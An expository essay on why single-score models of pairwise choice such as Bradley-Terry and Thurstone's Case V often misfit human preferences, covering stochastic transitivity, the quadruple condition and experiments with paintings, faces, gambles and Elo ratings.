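# Why one score per option often fails to explain human choices, and what can replace it

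## What does a score-based model of choice assume?

Models of pairwise choice describe how often people pick one option over another. Psychologists have used them to measure how heavy a weight feels or how good a sample of handwriting looks. Economists use them to study demand, chess organisations to rate players, and developers of language models to learn which answers people prefer. Most commonly used models assume that each option has a single hidden number, its latent score, and that the difference between two options' scores determines how often people choose one over the other. This idea combines several assumptions, some much stronger than others, and experiments have often contradicted it.

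The data are records of choices between two things at a time, and repeated choices are rarely all the same. Someone who takes tea over coffee today may take coffee tomorrow. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky concluded that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion" (quoted by Regenwetter and Dana). The basic quantity is therefore a choice probability. P(A over B) is how often people choose A when offered both A and B, and P(B over A) is one minus that. The arithmetic is the same whether this number describes a population or one person. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that in the study of demand it usually stands for the share of a population that prefers A, while in psychology it stands for one person's chance of choosing A on a given occasion.

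The choice probabilities for a set of options fill a square table, with 0.5 on the diagonal by convention. The table below covers three options, and nobody has yet tested A against C.

| Row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | ? |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | ? | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Models of choice differ in what they permit in the empty cell.

### Scores and link functions

An additive score model fills the table with a formula:

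P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the latent scores, and the link function F is an increasing curve that converts a difference of scores into a probability. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, add the condition that F(x) = 1 − F(−x). This condition makes the two probabilities for a pair sum to one and gives options with equal scores a 50:50 split. The formula uses only differences, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Statisticians usually remove this freedom by making the scores sum to zero.

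The psychologist Thurstone attributed the curve to noise in perception in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each time an observer looks at a specimen, such as a page of handwriting, they form an impression of where it falls on a scale of excellence. These impressions vary from one look to the next and form a bell curve around a typical value, which is the specimen's score. When the observer compares two specimens, they choose the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, so the link function is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

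The full law is more complicated than a score model. It divides the difference between the scores by the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B), where each σ measures how much the impressions of one specimen fluctuate and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. If r can differ from pair to pair, there are always more unknowns than observed proportions, so the problem has no solution. With a single r for all pairs, the smallest workable set is five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone then simplified the law further in steps. The last, Case V, assumes that the correlation is zero and that all specimens fluctuate equally, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Later writers usually mean Case V when they speak of the Thurstone model, though he recommended it only for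 "rather coarse scaling".

The most widely known score model takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess in 1928. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen ways of arriving at it. Each option has a positive strength π, and

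P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds of choosing A over B, P / (1 − P), then equal the ratio of the two strengths. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference, so the log-odds equal u(A) − u(B), where u = log π. This is an additive score model with the logistic link function F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The Bradley-Terry model also has an underlying account of noise. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh in which many small stimuli make up a sensation. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it follows a bell curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, it follows an extreme-value distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for either account of sensation.

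The Bradley-Terry model fills in the empty cell by multiplying the odds along the chain. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90. Thurstone's Case V gives 0.91. The mathematician Thomas Jech offered an intuitive reason for multiplying the odds. If A and C can meet only through B, A counts as the winner over C when A beats B and B beats C. C counts as the winner when both results go the other way, and in all other cases we reserve judgment. A wins with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and C with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which again gives odds of 28 to 3. Jech thought this was the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The method assumes that results against B are all one needs to know to compare A and C.

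In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his choice axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. With the strengths from the example, people choosing among all three options take A 65% of the time, B 28% and C 7%. If C is removed, the ratio of A to B stays at 7 to 3, so people take A 70% of the time. Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions. For complex ones, where people first sort the options into groups and then choose within a group, he expected the result to depend on the grouping.

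Arpad Elo's closely related rating system for chess assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around a rating, and that whoever performs better in a game wins it. In the common logistic version, a 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. A would be rated 147 points above B, and B 241 points above C. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so they change very little if A beats C and a lot if A loses.

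### Fitting the scores

Statisticians usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each ordered pair of options, they multiply the number of times people chose the first over the second by the logarithm of the model's probability for that choice. They then look for the scores that maximize the total across all pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the total has a single peak once the scores are required to sum to zero, so a computer can find it by repeatedly adjusting the scores to increase the total. At the peak, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues add that, for the scores to be finite, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other however one splits the options into two groups.

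Bradley-Terry scores can match every option's win total and still be wrong about every pair. Suppose people make 100 choices for each of the three pairs. A beats B in 70 of them, B beats C in 80, and A beats C in 75, where the chain of odds predicted 90. A then has 145 wins, B has 110 and C has 45. The best Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these totals exactly, but they give probabilities of 0.63 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.82 for A over C. Each probability is off by about seven points, and this error can't be seen from the scores alone.

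Scores remain popular because they describe choices with far fewer numbers than a full table of probabilities. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so a full table needs 4,950 probabilities. A score model needs only 100 scores, and one of these can be fixed arbitrarily because only the differences between scores matter. The model also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has tested. In principle, the probabilities for 99 pairs that link all the options in a chain are enough to determine every score, and the scores then predict the other 4,851 pairs. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) attributes the model's popularity to its interpretability and to how little computation is needed to estimate it.

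But the prediction for an untested pair depends on the link function as well as the data. The 0.90 probability of choosing A over C was calculated using the logistic curve, with no data on choices between A and C. A straight-line link function, where the probability rises in proportion to the difference in scores until it reaches one, would fit the two tested pairs just as well but predict that people always choose A over C.

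### Additivity, simple scalability and transitivity

A score model combines three claims that people often run together. Additivity is the claim that differences of scores fix the choice probabilities.

Simple scalability is a weaker assumption. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) defines it by the formula P(A over B) = F(u(A), u(B)), where F rises with the first score and falls with the second. Each option still has a single score for its comparisons with every other option, but a one-point gap near the top of the scale no longer has to produce the same probability as a one-point gap near the bottom. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) gives an equivalent condition that does not mention scores: people choose A over B at least half the time exactly when they choose A over every third option at least as often as they choose B over it.

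Transitivity is a condition on how people rank options. If choices have no noise, it means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For choice probabilities, it comes in three strengths. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C, each at least half the time.

- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires P(A over C) to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities.
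- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) requires it to be at least the smaller of them.
- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires it to be at least 0.5.

Tversky called weak stochastic transitivity (WST) "the most general probabilistic version of transitivity". It means that the majority choices are consistent with a single ranking of the options. The assumptions compare as follows for the empty cell.

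| Assumption | P(A over C), given 0.7 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | about 0.90 |
| SST | at least 0.8 |
| MST | at least 0.7 |
| WST | at least 0.5 |

Suppose an experimenter tests the missing pair, with enough choices to rule out chance. A result of 0.85 would count against Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V, but some other link function would fit it. At 0.75, no scores can fit, whatever the link function, although MST holds and the ranking A, B, C is intact. At 0.60, only WST holds. At 0.40, people usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so their choices form a cycle and give no ranking. A report that "the score model failed" could describe any of these four results, which call for different replacements.

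*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) arranges the models as a nested series. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are additive, additive models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), SST implies moderate stochastic transitivity (MST), and MST implies weak stochastic transitivity (WST). The differences between them are large. If people choose A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, WST still permits 51% for A over C, while MST requires at least 95%. To measure the difference, He and Natenzon count the ways the choice probabilities can be ordered from largest to smallest, given the ranking of the options. With three options, WST permits all six orders, MST permits four, and SST permits two, since P(A over C) has to come first. With five options, MST permits fewer than one in seventeen of the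 orders that WST permits.

### Why SST still allows a score

Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that SST and simple scalability are equivalent when the table is complete. The proof that simple scalability implies SST is short. Suppose the options have scores, with A's the highest and C's the lowest. Replacing B with A in the choice between B and C raises the first score in the formula, so P(A over C) is at least P(B over C). Replacing B with C in the choice between A and B lowers the second score, so P(A over C) is also at least P(A over B), and SST requires exactly these two inequalities.

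The other direction requires building the scores. Ryan picks any option as a yardstick and scores every option by how often people choose it over the yardstick. If the missing entry is 0.85 and C is the yardstick, the scores are 0.85 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.50 for C. The function F takes two scores and looks up in the table how often people choose the first option over the second, so F(0.85, 0.80) is 0.7. SST guarantees that F rises and falls with the scores as simple scalability requires.

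The equivalence requires a stricter SST than the one defined above, which allows ties between probabilities. Suppose people choose A over B, A over C and B over C two thirds of the time each. These choices satisfy SST as defined above. But B must score higher than C, so people should choose A over C more often than they choose A over B, and they don't. The stricter SST rules out this case by requiring that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both above 0.5, P(A over C) is above the larger of them. He and Natenzon tighten MST in a similar way, so that P(A over C) must exceed the smaller of the two unless all three probabilities are equal. In the worked example, "at least 0.8" becomes "above 0.8" and "at least 0.7" becomes "above 0.7", a difference that no finite set of choices can detect.

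Missing pairs matter more, because checking SST can then miss cases where no scores fit. Suppose people compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and chose the first option in each pair 70% of the time. No three options have all been compared with one another, so SST can't be checked. But no scores can fit these choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C, C above D and D above A.

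The scores that SST allows carry less information than Bradley-Terry scores. In the yardstick example, a gap of 0.05 between A and B goes with a choice probability of 0.7, and a gap of 0.30 between B and C goes with only 0.8. Ryan shows that any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, with F adjusted to match, so only the ranking of the scores matters. SST keeps a number for each option and drops only the rule that differences between the numbers determine the probabilities. With three options, some link function can always restore that rule. With four or more, some tables satisfy SST but fit no additive score model.

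## How can a clear ranking fit no set of scores?

An additive score model places the options on a line, so if B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A ranking sets only the order of the options, so choices can follow a clear ranking and still match no set of positions on a line.

### The four-option condition

Suppose A, B, C and D lie on the line in that order, with A highest. The distances from A to C and from B to D both include the stretch from B to C. The first also includes the stretch from A to B, and the second the stretch from C to D. So if A is further from B than C is from D, A must also be further from C than B is from D.

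The same argument works in symbols, whatever the order of the options:

1. If P(A over B) > P(C over D), then u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D), because the link function F never falls.
2. Adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides gives u(A) − u(C) > u(B) − u(D).
3. Applying F to both sides gives P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D).

This derivation assumes only that F never falls, so the condition applies to every additive score model. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, called a slightly stricter version the quadruple condition. Their version also covers ties, because it applies whenever P(A over B) is at least as large as P(C over D). SST is the special case where C and D are the same option. If people choose A over B at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C.

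The stricter version gives implausible results when choices are certain. People always take six cents over five and $500 over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in score, one extra cent would be worth as much as $500. Davidson and Marschak avoided this by assuming that no choice is ever certain. The looser version above allows F to level off at one, so it needs no such assumption.

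A table can satisfy the quadruple condition for every four options and still fit no set of scores. Ryan (2015) reviews the known results in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*. Gerard Debreu showed in 1958 that the condition is enough if the options are so plentiful that every intermediate probability occurs for some pair. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that it is not enough in general. Davidson and Marschak describe an exact test for a small, complete table. The test puts the probabilities in order, writes each step in that order as an inequality between two differences of scores, and checks whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities.

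We also have less reason to expect people to obey the quadruple condition than SST. Under SST, the better of two options should do at least as well as the other against any rival. The quadruple condition compares choices between A and B with choices between C and D, even though the two pairs may have nothing in common, and Ryan considers it "arguably less compelling from a normative point of view".

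### Four cars

Shah and colleagues give an example in which buyers break the condition for an understandable reason. Cars A, B, C and D travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and their comfort decreases in the same order. If two cars differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, buyers always choose the more fuel-efficient one. Otherwise they choose by comfort, and an ordinary score model describes these comfort-based choices.

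| Choice | Difference in fuel economy (km per litre) | Deciding attribute | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | Comfort | 6/8 |
| C over D | 6 | Comfort | 5/8 |
| A over C | 8 | Comfort | 7/8 |
| B over D | 12 | Fuel economy | 8/8 |
| A over D | 14 | Fuel economy | 8/8 |

Buyers choose A over B more often than C over D. Under an additive model, they must then choose A over C at least as often as B over D. But they choose A over C 7/8 of the time and B over D every time, so no set of scores fits, whatever the link function. The argument doesn't use the remaining pair, B and C. If choices by comfort follow the Bradley-Terry model, the other comfort figures imply that buyers choose B over C 70% of the time. The same comfort scores would predict that they choose B over D only 80% of the time.

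A is better than B on both attributes, B is better than C, and C is better than D. The choice probabilities satisfy SST, so the cars still have a clear ranking of A, B, C, D.

The problem arises because the importance of fuel economy depends on which two cars the buyer is comparing. In the example, buyers ignore fuel economy when the cars differ by less than 10 kilometres per litre and decide on it alone when they differ by more. A score attached to one car can't express this. If buyers instead gave each attribute a fixed weight and added the results, the total would be a single score and an additive model could fit, so having two attributes doesn't cause the problem by itself.

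The example also works when no choice is certain. Suppose buyers choose A over D 98% of the time, B over D 97% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The four-option condition still fails, since 7/8 is less than 97%. But the table now satisfies the stricter form of SST, so simple scalability holds and each car can have a single score.

### Why more data cannot cure the misfit

The misfit seen in the table of four cars can persist in a study of hundreds of options. Shah and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that, for any number of options from four upwards, some tables satisfy SST but stay at least a fixed distance from every additive score model, whatever its scores and link function. This minimum distance does not shrink as the number of options grows. Distance here is the average squared difference between the table's entries and the model's.

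To construct such a table, they replace each of the four cars with a group containing a quarter of all the options. Choices within a group are 50:50. Choices between groups have the probabilities in the car table, with 7/8 for group B over group C. Now take one option from each group and consider any additive model. There are two possibilities:

- The model gives A over B a probability no higher than C over D. The true values are 6/8 and 5/8, so the model has to close a gap of 1/8, and at least one of its two probabilities is wrong by 1/16 or more.
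- The model gives A over B a higher probability than C over D. The four-option condition then forces P(A over C) to be at least P(B over D). The true values are 7/8 and 8/8, so again at least one probability is wrong by 1/16 or more.

Every such set of four options therefore contains an error of at least six percentage points. These sets cover a fixed share of the table however large it becomes, so the average error can't shrink to zero. The root-mean-square error across the whole table is at least 1/32, or about three percentage points.

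That guaranteed error is modest, and the proposition proves only that such tables exist, not that human choices resemble them. Shah and colleagues note that the argument holds even if each entry moves by up to 1/32, as long as the table still satisfies SST, so these tables are not isolated cases.

Collecting more choices reduces the error due to chance, but even the best-fitting additive model gets the probabilities in these tables wrong. Shah and colleagues confirmed this by simulating choices from tables of this kind and fitting Thurstone's model to them. As they added options, the model's error stayed above a fixed level, while the error of a method that allows any SST table fell towards zero.

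Learning the link function from the data doesn't remove the problem either. The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with the logistic curve and fits the scores, then keeps the scores fixed and finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed choices. It repeats these two steps so that the error on those choices never rises. In tests on football, baseball and tennis results, this could improve both predictions and rankings. The method can correct a badly chosen curve, but the probabilities still depend only on differences between scores, so the four-option condition and Proposition 1 still apply.

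### A fitted ranking in the wrong order

No additive model fits the car example, but Bradley-Terry scores would still put the cars in the right order if buyers compared every pair equally often. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so with equal numbers of comparisons it has more predicted wins. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the scores rank the options by total wins. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, states this result for its own leaderboard. Under SST, a higher-ranked option does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every rival, so its win total can't be smaller.

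Without SST, scores can put the options in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of games between three players. In one, player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and player 2 almost always beats player 3.

| Row over column | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total against the others |
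|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

The majority ranking is 1, 2, 3, with no cycle. But SST would require player 1 to beat player 3 at least 95% of the time, so no link function can make a set of scores fit this game. It departs further from a score model than the car example does.

With equal numbers of games for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks player 2 first because player 2 wins the most games overall. The best-fitting scores give player 1 a 39% chance of beating player 2, but the true figure is 55%. Against player 3, they give player 1 a 71% chance and player 2 a 79% chance. All three predictions are wrong by about 16 percentage points. On the usual Elo scale, player 2 would be rated 77 points above player 1, even though player 1 beats each of the others more often than not.

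The reversal happens only when player 2 beats player 3 by a much larger margin than player 1 beats either opponent. If player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, player 2 takes first place only by beating player 3 more than 65% of the time. If player 1 wins at least two thirds of games against each opponent, player 2 can't overtake. Bertrand and colleagues computed Elo scores across the whole family and found the failures where player 1 has a slight lead and player 2 beats player 3 decisively. They propose giving each player two scores, one for strength and one for consistency.

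Vadori and Savani (2023) show in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that Elo can recover the right order if one first compresses the margins of victory. They define a margin as twice the win probability minus one, so the margins in the example are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A suitable S-shaped curve brings large and small margins close together without changing who beats whom. For three players with equal numbers of games, player 1 comes first once the largest margin is less than three times the smallest. They prove that enough compression works for any number of players, as long as a clear ranking exists and no pair is tied.

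This method can require a lot of data. As the margins become nearly equal, the fitted order comes close to ranking players by how many opponents each one beats, so a 51% win rate against an opponent counts almost as much as a 95% win rate. We must then determine which player is more likely to win in even the closest pairs, which can take thousands of games for a single pair.

### Scores as a measure of average performance

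Defenders of the ordinary fit can reply that it measures how well each player does on average, rather than who beats whom. Against an opponent picked at random from the other two, player 1 wins 55% of the time and player 2 wins 70%. A team that needs as many wins as possible from a round-robin tournament should therefore send player 2, even though someone betting on a match between players 1 and 2 should back player 1. An option's average probability of being chosen against the others is its Borda score, and with balanced data the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by this score.

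*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives a related defence by treating Bradley-Terry scores as a summary of the table. They are the scores whose differences come closest, in squared distance, to the log-odds of the choices, and they exist whether or not the model is true. When every pair counts equally, each option's score is in effect an average of its log-odds against the others, and these scores also rank player 2 first.

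The reply is a good defence of the order if the user wants average performance. But the predictions for individual pairs are still 16 points off. The average also depends on who else is in the pool. If player 3 retires, player 1 moves into first place even though no result between players 1 and 2 has changed.

An ordinary fit measures average performance only if the games are balanced. Suppose players 1 and 2 play 100 games, players 1 and 3 play 100, and players 2 and 3 play only 10, with the same probabilities as before. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores now put player 1 slightly ahead, with a 51% chance of beating player 2. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom once the assumption of transitivity is dropped. The three-player example shows that this can happen even when there is a clear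 ranking.

Small effects of this kind can matter on a close leaderboard. Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between the outputs of two anonymous models, and it fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair, and that the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. With leads that narrow, comparing some models more often than others could affect the order if no set of scores fits the votes.

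Giving every pair equal weight, as in the summary based on log-odds, removes the dependence on the schedule. But it first requires an estimate of the choice probability for every pair, including the untested pairs whose probabilities the scores were supposed to predict.

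## Do human choices pass the tests that scores imply?

SST, MST and WST are conditions on choice probabilities, which experimenters have to estimate by counting repeated choices. The obvious method is to ask one person the same question many times, and people do change their answers. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several studies in which participants chose twice between gambles with about the same average payout and reversed their choice in roughly a quarter of the pairs. In a 2001 experiment by John Hey, 53 participants made the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. They changed 11% of their choices from the first session to the second, and only one participant made identical choices in the last three sessions.

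Participants may also remember what they chose before. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that people almost always repeated their first choice between two wagers, and they suspected memory. An experimenter can avoid this by asking many people once each, but the resulting frequencies combine the choices of people who disagree. The experimenter can also avoid it by never repeating a pair, but then has to judge each probability from a single choice. Experimenters have used both of these methods as well as repeated questioning, which makes their results hard to compare.

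### How often chance alone breaks the conditions

Suppose someone follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. All three transitivity conditions hold, but an experimenter sees only a limited number of choices. The table shows how often the observed rate of choosing A over C would be too low by chance.

| Apparent failure | 20 choices per pair | 200 choices per pair |
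|---|---|---|
| SST: A over C is below the larger of the other two | 34% | 4% |
| MST: A over C is below the smaller of the other two | 10% | under 1% |
| WST: A over C is below half | 2% | almost never |

When two options are equally good, chance alone can make choices appear to violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST). Suppose B and C have the same score and A is clearly better than both. Any score model then gives A the same chance against each of them, but the observed frequencies will differ slightly. If B is chosen over C more often than not, SST requires A to do at least as well against C as against B. The observed frequencies will violate this requirement about half the time, however many choices the experimenter collects.

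If all three options are equally good, SST appears to fail in about 75% of large experiments. A quarter of the experiments produce a cycle. In the rest, SST requires the most lopsided split to be between the first and last options in the observed ranking, which happens only a third of the time. By the same reasoning, MST appears to fail half the time and WST a quarter of the time.

A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the options are and how many choices each frequency is based on. Even when a score model is exactly right, SST will seem to fail more often than MST, and MST more often than WST.

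### Paintings and faces

Two online experiments in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022) show how misleading such counts can be. In the first, 145 people saw every pair of 20 abstract paintings and clicked on the one they liked better. The second used new participants and 20 photographs of young adults' faces, half of men and half of women. Kattner and Gast excluded one person from each experiment whose choices looked random. Each set of 20 images contains 1,140 triples.

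| | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 144 | 196 |
| Triples violating SST | 206 | 200 |
| Triples violating MST | 12 | 6 |
| Triples violating WST | 2 | 2 |
| Test of the Bradley-Terry model | p = 0.63 | p = 0.003 |

The last row gives the probability of a misfit at least this large if the Bradley-Terry model were true. The model fits the paintings well, even though 18% of the triples violate SST. In one of these triples, participants chose a painting by John Wells over another of his works in 94 of 144 choices, or 65%. They split evenly between that second work and a painting by André Masson, but chose the first Wells over the Masson only 57% of the time, when SST requires at least 65%. This shortfall of eight percentage points has a standard error of about six, so chance could easily explain it.

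The faces produced slightly fewer SST violations than the paintings, but the Bradley-Terry model failed. The failure is statistically clear but small. The test statistic was 225, compared with an expected 171 if the model were true. Spread over 190 pairs with 196 choices each, the excess corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points per pair.

Kattner and Gast traced the misfit to gender. A model that treated the face's gender as an additional attribute fit acceptably (p = 0.08). Separate Bradley-Terry models for male and female participants also fit acceptably (p = 0.70 for each), which suggests that a single set of scores failed partly because men and women liked different faces.

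The latent scores also agreed with participants' ratings of the pictures on a 21-point scale. They accounted for 97% of the variation in the paintings' average ratings after the pairwise choices and 98% for the faces. They agreed less closely with ratings of the paintings from before the choices, accounting for 89% of the variation. Kattner and Gast cite earlier successes of the Bradley-Terry model with pain, food quality, unpleasant sounds, facial attractiveness and insurance packages.

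They overstate the result when they also conclude that the good fit for the paintings proves people judged every pair by the same criteria. A test that finds no significant misfit can't rule out a small one, and the frequencies describe the group rather than any one participant. Individual participants were quite consistent, though. On average, a participant's choices formed cycles in 39 of the 1,140 triples of paintings, compared with the 285 expected from random choices.

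### Wagers that never repeat

Davidson and Marschak solved the memory problem by never offering the same pair of wagers twice. Seventeen Stanford students each made 319 choices over three sessions. In nearly all of these choices, both wagers had two equally likely outcomes, each a gain or loss of at most 56 cents. The students played about a third of their chosen wagers for real money. The choices included all three possible pairs from each of 76 triples of wagers.

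With one choice per pair, intransitivity is visible only as a cycle. Students choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Davidson and Marschak calculated that the rate would be 18.75% if the choice probabilities were spread evenly over the values WST allows, and 13.75% if they were spread evenly over those SST allows. The students' actual rate was 10.4%, and it fell from 13.9% in the first session to 6.8% in the third. On this basis Davidson and Marschak accepted WST for all 17 students and SST for 15 of them.

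This is weak evidence for SST. If a student chose A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 90% of the time in every triple, every triple would violate both SST and MST. But only about 9% of the triples would produce a cycle, so the test would almost certainly accept SST. If a student instead followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the 60%, 60% and 69% probabilities above, 22% of triples would produce cycles, and the test would probably reject SST.

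The rate of cycles mostly reflects how far the probabilities are from 50:50. Davidson and Marschak's figures fit this explanation. They pooled these triples with 76 others designed to test differences in utility, then split them by how much the wagers' average payouts differed. Of the triples in which no pair differed by more than half a cent, 20% were cyclic, compared with 9% of the rest.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence on additivity. Davidson and Marschak tested only triples, not the quadruple condition, and three options are too few to separate additivity from SST.

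### Stronger evidence against SST

Rieskamp and colleagues conclude that an "overwhelming number of studies" contradict SST. They give three rates of violation:

- Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt found violations in 25% of triples in 1961, when people chose between monetary gambles with different variances.
- Betty Griswold and Duncan Luce found violations in 26% of triples in 1962, with gambles for cigarettes.
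- Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno found violations in 46% of triples in 1971, when they asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour.

These percentages alone don't prove that SST fails. The first two are not far above the 18% for paintings, where a score model fits, and even 46% would be possible under SST if many of the options were nearly tied. Violations are more convincing evidence when they are large and follow a pattern that can be predicted from the options.

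In a 1992 experiment by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, people compared three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3.00, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. The choice probabilities were 0.59 for A over B, 0.72 for B over C and 0.51 for A over C. SST requires the last probability to be at least 0.72, so it is 21 percentage points too low. With 100 independent choices per pair, the standard error of that difference would be about seven points. The result appeared whether or not participants were paid according to the gambles' outcomes. One weakness is that these probabilities, reported by Rieskamp and colleagues, were converted from participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble to another.

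Mellers and Biagini explained the pattern in 1994 by the similarity of B and C. Both offer a small chance of winning, so people pay more attention to the difference in prizes, and B looks much better than C. They reanalysed several older data sets and found violations of SST in the triples where this explanation predicts them, whereas chance violations would not be concentrated there. David Krantz in 1967 and Tversky and Russo in 1969 had already linked failures of SST to how comparable the options are. As Si describes Tversky and Russo's approach, if the experimenter knows which option is better, the frequency of wrong choices shows how difficult the comparison is.

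Jerome Busemeyer tested simple scalability more directly in 1985. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure amount, either a loss or a gain of one cent. There were two gambles, and both paid zero on average, but the standard deviation of the payoffs was 5 cents for the low-risk gamble and 50 cents for the high-risk one. The table shows how often participants chose each gamble over the sure amount.

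| Gamble | Over a sure loss of 1 cent | Over a sure gain of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| High-risk | 0.56 | 0.50 |

If each option had a single score, the first column would mean that the low-risk gamble scores higher than the high-risk gamble. People should then also choose it more often than the high-risk gamble when the alternative is the sure gain, but they choose it 20 percentage points less often. Changing the sure amount by two cents shifted the choice rate by 45 points for the low-risk gamble and by only 6 for the high-risk gamble. No link function can fit both columns, because they require opposite rankings of the same two gambles.

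### Why some researchers say that SST survives

The statistical literature often describes the evidence differently. Shah and colleagues write that experiments have rejected score models with a link function but have supported SST. They cite the same four works for both statements, and quote one of them as finding that "SST usually survives scrutiny". If this were right, the natural response would be to drop the link function and keep SST. At least two of the four works don't support that reading:

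- Davidson and Marschak accepted SST for most students, but they didn't reject additive score models. They presented their results as support for the conditions that such a model implies.
- Tversky's 1972 work introduced elimination by aspects, a model in which people discard options that lack a feature they are attending to. Tversky used it to explain failures of independence from irrelevant alternatives, a condition that is equivalent to SST. Kattner and Gast note that the model requires only MST.

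The others are McLaughlin and Luce's 1965 experiment on preferences between bittersweet solutions and Ballinger and Wilcox's *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (1997), the source of the quotation. Ballinger and Wilcox used a particular kind of lottery choice to test six restrictions on choice probabilities. Two held, one for pooled data and one for individuals, but the versions with specific formulas failed.

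This is evidence for SST in those choices, but weaker evidence against additivity than it appears. Ballinger and Wilcox rejected only particular link functions, so another one might still fit.

The lotteries used may also explain why SST held. Ballinger and Wilcox used common-ratio choices, which start with a pair such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one. The experimenter then creates another pair by multiplying both chances of winning by the same factor. Every pair therefore involves the same kind of trade-off, between a likelier small prize and a less likely large one.

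The other data in which SST or a score model did well also came from fairly uniform sets. Davidson and Marschak used even-chance wagers and tried to match the two wagers in each pair closely, and Kattner and Gast selected abstract paintings of similar complexity. The clearest failures come from sets in which some pairs are much easier to compare than others, as with Mellers's gambles B and C. So the two literatures may disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of options. This is an inference from separate experiments; none gave the same people both kinds of set.

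Research on the common-ratio effect shows how much the selection of options can matter. People first choose between a sure payment and a larger prize that they might not win. They then choose between the same two prizes, with both probabilities scaled down by the same factor. Under expected utility theory, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, so someone who prefers the sure payment in the first pair should also prefer the likelier prize in the second. The common-ratio effect is a switch to the riskier lottery in the second pair.

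Randomness in people's choices can look like a switch in preference. Suppose the sure payment scores one point higher than the lottery, which under the logistic curve means that people choose it 73% of the time. Dividing both options' chances of paying out by four also divides the difference in scores by four, so the probability falls to 56% even though the preference has not changed.

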